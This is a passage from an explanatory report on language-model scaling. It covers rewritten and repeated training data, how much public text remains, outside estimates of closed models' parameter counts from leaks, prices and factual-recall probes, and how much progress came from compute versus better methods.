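Here M is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R is the share of training tokens that are rewritten. The factor of four covers reading the original page and writing the new one, at two operations per parameter for each token. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a third of the text rewritten, rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter model, but it would nearly double the compute for a 400-million-parameter model. This helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP.

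Roberts and colleagues trained 22-billion-parameter models with and without rewritten text at 10²² FLOP. The rewritten text lowered the average loss over 16 collections from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. About a third of that gain came from a single collection of programming code, and the loss on one standard collection of English web pages did not improve. The web text contained little code, but the rewriting model had been trained on a great deal of it, so part of the benefit was knowledge passed on from that model. But the model trained with rewritten text predicted 10 of the 16 collections better than the rewriting model did, and used about a tenth as much training compute.

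A second experiment mostly removed this outside help. Roberts and colleagues trained each rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model and gave it the same number of parameters. The only outside text was a set of 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding rewrites gave a lower loss than any number of passes over the original text. Rewriting a page evidently lets a model learn more from it, even when the rewriter has learned little from outside those 5 billion tokens.

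The order of the text also matters. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them rich in code. They put the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time and measured the loss on code. With one common learning-rate schedule, loss on code was lowest when the code-rich text came well before the end of the run, where developers usually put their best text. Concentrating the code-rich text at this point also worked better than spreading it evenly. They could predict the point from the optimizer's settings before training began.

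### Does quantity still count?

Filtering helps a developer that has only enough compute to train on part of the web, because it selects the better part. A developer with enough compute to train on all of it several times has less reason to discard text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), using random samples of Common Crawl as small stand-ins for the web. The smallest had 670 million tokens. They trained models on the full sample and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it, and repeated the text many times during training.

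The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Mohri and colleagues then added pages whose words they had shuffled. A 15-million-parameter model did worse with these pages, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of the amounts of shuffled text they tried. Shuffled pages still contain some information about which words appear together, and a large enough model can use it.

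It is much less certain how soon this could matter for real training runs. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated that the full 240-trillion-token crawl would beat RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs to date, and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text. They also used only dense models and no synthetic text. But Reflection's experiments point in the same direction at a more practical scale. When it sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers, its smallest models did best with the top three tiers, and the largest in that test did best with the top six.

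These experiments can be read in two ways. One is that capability does not come from the quantity of text. Li and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their pool and got better models, and equal amounts of text from two sets gave very different results. The other is that quantity matters, but D should count only useful tokens, because models learn little from spam and duplicates. On this reading, models keep improving as the number of useful tokens grows.

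The second reading fits the evidence better. It explains why filtering helps most when compute is scarce, and it allows the scaling laws to hold for any one kind of text. But it considerably weakens the popular claim. A page of shuffled words harms one model and helps another, and a page of code can be more useful at one point in training than at another. A dataset therefore has no fixed number of useful tokens that an outsider could count. Researchers find out how useful text is by training models on it, and much of the skill in building a training set is in doing this with little compute.

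### Repeating the same text

A developer that runs short of good text can use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the Chinchilla formula to cover this. It replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

D' = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−R / r)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and r is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Suppose r is 15 and a developer has 100 billion distinct tokens. Four passes then count as 372 billion fresh tokens, close to the full 400 billion. Forty-one passes count as only 1.5 trillion instead of 4.1 trillion, and no number of passes can count as more than 1.6 trillion.

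According to this formula, extra passes become useless but never harmful. Later experiments contradict that. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), loss began to rise when the researchers repeated text too many times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the same after training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. Larger models suffered sooner, because they can memorize a small body of text more easily. In its simplest form, their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

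Penalty = P × R × N / U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per distinct token.

Lovelace and colleagues then compared the three formulas by training models with the settings each one produced for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, which resulted in a loss of 3.02 in natural-log units. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a loss of 2.96, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a loss of 2.88. When distinct text is scarce, a developer may therefore do better to use compute for more parameters than for more passes. This is some support for the other half of the popular claim, that parameter counts drive capability.

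The damage also depends on the training method. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero during training, which discourages memorization, and raising it to ten times the usual value cut the penalty by about 70%. The limit does not apply to all later training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repetition substantially improved results when models learned from long written reasoning.

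Developers already repeat their best text in training, though cautiously. The Allen Institute limited Olmo 3 to roughly four to seven passes over any one kind of text. Reflection trained on its English web text 1.5 times on average and its code 2.3 times.

### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the possibility of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends at the time continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models for an unusually long time.

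That period has now begun, and the disclosed token counts are still well below the stock. In 2026, Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The 23.8 trillion total is about 50% more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but only about 8% of the central estimate of the stock and less than a quarter of the low estimate. Leading developers rarely publish their token counts, so some may be much closer to the limit.

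The central estimate may also be too high by the standards developers now apply. After removing exact copies, Reflection had 111 trillion tokens of web text. It kept less than a tenth of them, and about half of what it discarded was near-copies. Developers today are short of text that passes their filters, so they repeat and rewrite the text that does. If Mohri and colleagues are right, some of the rejected text will become worth using, but only in training runs that use far more compute than any so far.

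## How large are the leading models, and how can outsiders tell?

The experiments described so far used models with published parameter counts, but developers usually keep the counts for the leading commercial models secret. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but left GPT-4's size out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic have generally not published the sizes of their flagship models either.

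Outsiders estimate the leading models' parameter counts from leaks, prices, hardware or the facts the models can reproduce. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of five or more. This makes it hard to test whether parameter counts drive capability, because the counts are least certain for the most capable models.

### Leaks and executives' remarks

The best-known figure, 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, comes from a 2023 leak. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lent it some support in 2024 by presenting hardware results for a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", though the label does not include "GPT-4". Many later estimates assume this figure is correct.

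Elon Musk has been more open about the sizes of Grok, the model family of his company xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those two at 3 trillion each. Grok 4.20, a later model, is much smaller. The blogger alby13 (2026) reported that Musk described it as half the size of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a tenth the size of Claude Opus, and "a very strong model for its size". With Grok 4.20 at about 0.5 trillion parameters, Sonnet would have about 1 trillion and Opus about 5 trillion.

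Musk is in a position to know how large the Grok models are, but his figures for Claude deserve much less weight. Anthropic had released several versions of Sonnet and Opus by then, and they may not all be the same size. Grok also looked better in the comparison the larger its rivals were. Musk may have guessed the numbers or heard them from someone who knew.

The Grok figures fit poorly with the view that capability follows parameter count. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, has 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). Musk called it "Opus-class", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company's own chart shows it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. If Musk's figures are right, xAI cut its models to a sixth of their size, then partly reversed the cut, and still kept pace with competitors.

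### Price and speed of output

A chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a smaller model can usually run faster and more cheaply. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used this relationship in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

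Erdil used speed and price to estimate the size of GPT-4o. It produced 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. He concluded that GPT-4o had to be around an eighth the size of GPT-4 to run comfortably at over 100 tokens per second, but warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

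The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less well supported. Anthropic offered that model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. A company with a very efficient setup might just have broken even serving a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, which implies a smaller model. Both estimates also start from the leaked size of GPT-4, so an error in the leak would affect them.

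His broader conclusion was that leading models had shrunk nearly tenfold since GPT-4. The evidence for this is better, because some of it comes from models with published sizes. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. Llama 3.3 is smaller than GPT-4 unless the leaked figure for GPT-4 is at least about 25 times too high.

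Erdil attributed the shrinkage partly to training smaller models on more text, and partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match a larger one. Distillation makes it harder to tell how much size contributes to capability, because some of a small model's ability may come from a large one that the developer never released. He did not expect the shrinkage to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

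A cruder calculation compares the speeds of two models. Amazon has run the open model gpt-oss-120b at about 1,750 tokens per second and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 57. The open model has 5.1 billion active parameters of about half a byte each, so the hardware was reading roughly 4,500 gigabytes of parameters per second. At the same rate, Opus 4.5 would have about 80 gigabytes of active parameters, or about 160 billion parameters at 4 bits each and 80 billion at 8 bits. The calculation assumes that Amazon runs both models on similar hardware and in a similar way, and it does not estimate total parameters.

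Prices also reflect business decisions. Axios reported that a million output tokens cost $6 for Grok 4.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A company trying to win customers may charge less, so this roughly fourfold difference doesn't show that Opus is four times as large. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, those two models cost less than half as much as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Anthropic shrank the model, found cheaper ways to run it or accepted a lower margin.

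Such estimates tend to lose their error margins when people repeat them. Alan Thompson, who maintains a widely copied table of model sizes, explains that "2T" in the table means roughly 1 trillion to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with a wider margin. He also cites Erdil's 200 billion as an outside check on his own figure for OpenAI's o1, although Erdil gave that number for GPT-4o.

### The memory of the chips

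A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, so the memory capacity of the hardware it runs on can give a rough idea of the total. In an example from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes.

Developers prefer to fit a model into one group of chips with very fast connections, because spreading it over several groups slows it down. A common group used to be a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI lists 13.4 terabytes of memory for a rack of the newer GB200 chips and 20.7 terabytes for a rack of GB300s.

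Estimating a parameter count from memory also requires assumptions about how many bits each parameter takes and how much memory the developer sets aside for the text of users' requests. If half the memory holds parameters, the H100 server has room for 640 billion parameters at 4 bits each or 320 billion at 8 bits, and the GB200 rack has room for 13.4 trillion or 6.7 trillion, respectively.

Estimating a model's size from hardware memory gives the size that would be convenient to run, but developers sometimes choose another. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, mostly stored at 8 bits, do not fit on one H100 server, so DeepSeek spread the model over many servers. Online commentators who used this method on OpenAI's GPT-5 reached figures from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters. Epoch AI used the open model Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for the leading closed models in its forecast of chip demand,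 and acknowledged that little is known about the closed models' architecture.

### How many facts fit in a parameter?

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, proposed measuring size through knowledge instead. A model can reason its way to the answer to a mathematics problem, but it cannot work out the year in which a particular museum opened. Unless it can look the year up, its parameters must contain it. A model that knows F facts, each of which takes b bits to store, therefore needs at least this many parameters:

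N ≥ F × b / c

Here c is the number of bits that one parameter can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training models on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT.

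Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter depend on the experiment. Li cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but had models memorize random labels, and found about 0.8 bits.

Suppose a model stores the founding years of a billion organizations, and each year could be any of about 500, so storing it takes about 9 bits. The model would then need at least 2.5 billion parameters if each one stores 3.6 bits, 4.5 billion at 2 bits, or 11 billion at 0.8 bits, and more to store the organizations' names.

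Nobody can list everything a large model knows, so the formula cannot give a real model's size, but it does explain why knowledge and size should be related. Li estimated sizes by testing models of known size and extrapolating.

### A line through 89 open models

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. A model is asked for the capital of Norway in the first tier, the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth, and the river into which the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows in the seventh. The tiers are based on the answers of six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

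A correct answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly correct answers. A model's score is its average over the seven tiers. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

Score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the total number of parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters add 0.147 to the score, and size explains 92% of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, the formula has to run the other way:

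N = 10^((score − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10^3.99 is about 9,800. The unit is billions of parameters, so the estimate is about 9.8 trillion. The published estimate is 9.7 trillion because it uses more precise constants.

Small errors in the score produce large errors in the estimate. If GPT-5.5 had scored 0.669, the estimate would be 4.5 trillion parameters, and at 0.769 it would be 21.5 trillion. A difference of 0.05 in the score changes the estimate by a factor of 2.2. Changing 70 of the 1,400 answers from correct to "I don't know" would lower the score by that much, as would changing 35 from correct to wrong.

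Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.6, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of three. But the method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Li suspected that post-training caused both errors, because it affects whether a model answers, guesses or declines.

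A further problem with closed models is that GPT-5.5's estimated size is six times that of the largest model used to fit the line. Much of GPT-5.5's lead also comes from the sixth tier, where it scored 38.5% and the largest open model in the test scored 1%. Open models' scores on that tier hardly rose with size, so they provide almost no evidence of how large a model must be to answer those questions.

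The method also conflicts with the estimates based on price and speed. The April version puts GPT-4 at 666 billion parameters and GPT-4o at 720 billion. The leaked size of GPT-4 is nearly three times as high, and Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is less than a third as high. If the leak and Erdil's estimate are both right, OpenAI cut the size of its main model by about a factor of nine, whereas the line fitted to factual knowledge shows no cut. The estimate for Grok 4, 3.2 trillion, is close to Musk's figure of 3 trillion.

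### What an independent check found

Two researchers reran the published code and found that it replaced every negative tier score with zero, although the paper stated that tier scores could fall below zero. Small models often answer hard questions wrongly instead of declining to answer, and the zero floor raised their scores by removing the penalty for this. This made the line relating score to size too flat, so it assigned too large a size to any high score.

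The researchers also flagged 131 questions, most of them hard, as ambiguous or wrong. Some asked about a scientist who shared a name with another scientist, and others about a place name shared by several towns. After removing the floor and these questions, they estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They cautioned against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size, and saw the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices.

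Li accepted the criticism in a public reply and recalculated the estimate for GPT-5.5 using other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. The results ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that the paper should have given a range instead of a single number.

A later version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also corrects or replaces many questions. The table compares the estimates for two models.

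| Model | Li, April 2026 | Independent check | Li, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.54 trillion |

Even the order of models by estimated size changed between versions. The April version estimates OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at well above that. The later version keeps the same estimate for GPT-4.1 but puts Opus 4.7 at a quarter of that size. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses has an advantage over one that declines to answer, and Claude models often decline.

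Claude Sonnet 4 scores 21.5 percentage points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the new scoring, which would make it about 22 times smaller on the new line. But Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Li attributes most of the gap to this difference. Li treats the size estimates for models that decline many questions as lower bounds.

In the later version, several scoring rules fit the open models almost equally well, but their estimates for the same closed model differ by a factor of two or three. Better agreement with the open models therefore cannot settle which rule is right.

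### Newer models

The later version also estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters. The paper's 90% margin is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which gives a range of about 1.1 trillion to 11 trillion. That margin covers only the scatter among open models and excludes the uncertainty about scoring. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release of Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists both models' parameter counts and architectures as undisclosed.

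OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rumored to have 10 trillion parameters. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated this figure from rumors on the social network X before the model's release. The article compares it with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and concludes that OpenAI's models have grown more than fivefold, but neither number comes from OpenAI. The firmest recent figures are still those Musk has given for his own company's models. Basenor reported that he said in July 2026 that a model with 2 trillion parameters had nearly finished its initial training.

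The obscure questions can also help show whether a new version is a newly trained model or an old one with more post-training. Two unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share a base model. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share was below 10%, about what Li found for models from different companies. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen questions, but they give some reason not to infer a model's size from its version number, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.1 from scratch without making it larger.

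### Facts follow size more closely than reasoning does

The independent check undermined the estimates for closed models but confirmed the paper's findings about open ones, whose sizes are public. Larger models know more obscure facts, and in mixture-of-experts models this knowledge tracks total parameters. In the April version, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explained 51%. The gap is partly due to most of the models having similar numbers of active parameters. Active parameters did only slightly worse than total parameters at predicting the size of a left-out model. Still, the result fits the experiments in which extra experts lowered the loss without adding compute per token.

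The check also confirmed that models of a given size have not become better at recalling obscure facts. The comparison covers 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026. Other researchers had claimed that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to factual recall, a new model should score as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the parameters added about 0.041 to the score in this sample, so scores at a fixed size should have risen by 0.0117 a month, or 0.14 a year. They changed by −0.001 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result held when the two researchers removed the floor, and when they accounted for differences between developers and model families.

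Tests that demand more reasoning show a different pattern. The table uses figures from Li's later version. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The second column shows the share of score variation that model size explains, and the third shows how fast scores rose among models of the same size.

| Test | Variation explained by size | Change per month at a fixed size |
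|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 90% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | +1.99 points |

At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year. The scores on the four standard tests come from the developers themselves, and the SimpleQA comparison includes only ten models. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

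The popular claim that parameter count drives capability holds up well for recall of obscure facts. Years of better methods have not enabled small open models to recall as many of these facts as large ones. The amount of training text per parameter also grew quickly over this period, with no visible effect on recall among models of the same size. This may be because small models were already close to the limit of what they could store, or because developers filtered out pages containing such facts.

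The content of the text matters too. Among the 345 computer scientists in the test, citation counts and a related measure explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized them. Models recognized scientists with very popular software or a dedicated Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, regardless of citations. Li infers that a model learns a fact when it appears on many pages, although the study did not count those pages.

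The claim is much weaker for reasoning, because models have improved quickly without growing. A developer that wants a model to answer questions about obscure facts can also let it search the web instead of adding parameters.

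## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from better methods?

Small models now answer science questions that much larger ones got wrong a few years ago, so parameter counts cannot explain all of the progress. But developers also train small models on far more text than before, which takes compute and so counts as scale. Algorithmic progress is the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. It comes from better methods or data that let a developer reach the same result with less training compute.

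Estimates of the split between scale and better methods differ widely. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier up to early 2025 to compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. The two statements cover different years and rest on compute figures of very different quality.

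### Turning better scores into saved compute

To separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, researchers need to know how much a score rises when a developer adds compute without changing the methods. They can then compare models from different years, subtract the gain that extra compute explains, and calculate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to achieve the rest. If last year's methods would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that this year's methods reach with 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency has risen sixfold.

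Two problems make it hard to measure how much scale and better methods each contributed. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero on them and later ones get nearly everything right. Developers have also increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a formula fitted to both compute and date cannot easily separate the effects of the two on scores.

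Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the first problem by building a capabilities index, a single score calculated from many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability K and the benchmark's difficulty H:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (K − H)))

Here s describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%.

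Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of K, H and s that fitted them best. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. Zero on the capability scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

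Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. So AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

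A single index number hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Scores also depend on the tester's instructions and on how much computation the model may spend on each answer. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained 71% of the variation on average, which is enough to follow broad trends.

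### A sixfold gain each year, give or take a lot

For the second problem, Ho and colleagues used model families. Meta trained each generation of Llama in several sizes with one recipe, so differences within a generation mostly show the effect of compute. They assumed a straight line:

K = k × ln(C) + q

Averaged over three generations of Llama, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among leading models, excluding those that learned from a larger model, better methods added 0.297 units a year. That is equivalent to about six times the compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6), so a developer could reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

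The estimate depends heavily on k, which rests on only four models in each generation.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means adding compute improves capability only a little, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. The full range therefore runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year.

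The same figures give a rough split between methods and compute. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If methods added 0.3 of that, they supplied slightly more than half of the progress and compute the rest. This is the best simple answer for the years before 2026, but an error in k could change the split substantially in either direction.

### Why scale can dominate at the top and matter less below it

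Mertens and colleagues used one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and many more models. They collected scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and calculated compute as 6 × N × D. They then fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on its compute, release period and developer. They attributed any variation in scores that these three factors didn't explain to the individual model.

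Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 69%. Between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024), progress shared by all developers was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute. Measured between the periods' midpoints, that is about 3.5-fold a year, lower than the sixfold estimate but well within its range.

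The leading models' compute grew much faster than that. The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5. In the team's data, compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone could account for the whole rise in the top score. The share of the best model's performance that the team attributed to compute rose from 77% to 88%.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and a developer's own methods contributed about equally to making small models efficient. They also found that, among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting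 for release period.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and compute, period and developer together left nearly half of it unexplained. This is compatible with the result for the frontier. Differences in compute explain why the best models of early 2025 scored so much higher than those of 2023, but a developer choosing between two models trained with similar compute would learn little from comparing their compute.

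*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures progress using parameters instead of compute. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match that model's score, divided by the number the model actually has. The highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly an elevenfold increase per year.

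Methods did not necessarily improve elevenfold a year, because more training text also raises density. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion lowers its loss by 0.053. A model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 23 billion parameters to reach the same loss. The extra text therefore nearly triples the smaller model's density without any new method, but training takes fifteen times the compute. Density is useful to someone who wants to run a model cheaply, but it is a poor measure of algorithmic progress. It also depends on the test, since models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts.

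### Which methods made the difference?

The studies above credit methods with whatever progress compute doesn't explain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the methods themselves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier statistical estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A different team that also included Ho produced that estimate.

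The researchers first took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer optimizers and ways of representing a word's position and keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most of these saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch away from older LSTM networks, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the effects of some improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better tokenizers and better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

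Because of the gap between 100 and 22,000, the researchers tested whether some methods help more at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and transformers, the type of network that replaced LSTMs, in sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, an early transformer and a modern one improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the many small changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at each scale.

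Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, produced the following account.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's split of parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms so that the individual gains can be added. The Chinchilla correction is one of them because Kaplan's advice did little harm to small models and more to large ones.

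These are long extrapolations from an experiment whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in a slope grows with every further tenfold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two changes still supplied most of the gain, but the total is much less certain. The 22,000 figure is also 6.5 times that total. Better training data, which they did not test, could explain some of the difference. The 22,000 figure may also be too high, because they cite an objection that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce it about tenfold.

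If this account is roughly right, developers with small budgets have gained far less from a decade of research than the headline figure suggests. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, would give over ten years.

### What Anthropic disclosed

All of these studies end before the models of 2026. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and a statement about compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The article carries some weight because Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, which helped establish the case for scale.

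机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, summarizes that statement. Algorithmic progress in recent years has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability, and pretraining loss is now a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and second author on the 2020 study, added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

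Two years earlier, in 2024, Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a model just under the limit of 10²⁶ would have used at most 2.6 times as much. At the average k above, a 2.6-fold increase adds about 0.16 units of capability, or less than four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The Claude models below the limit must therefore owe nearly all their improvement over 2024's models to something other than the size of the training run.

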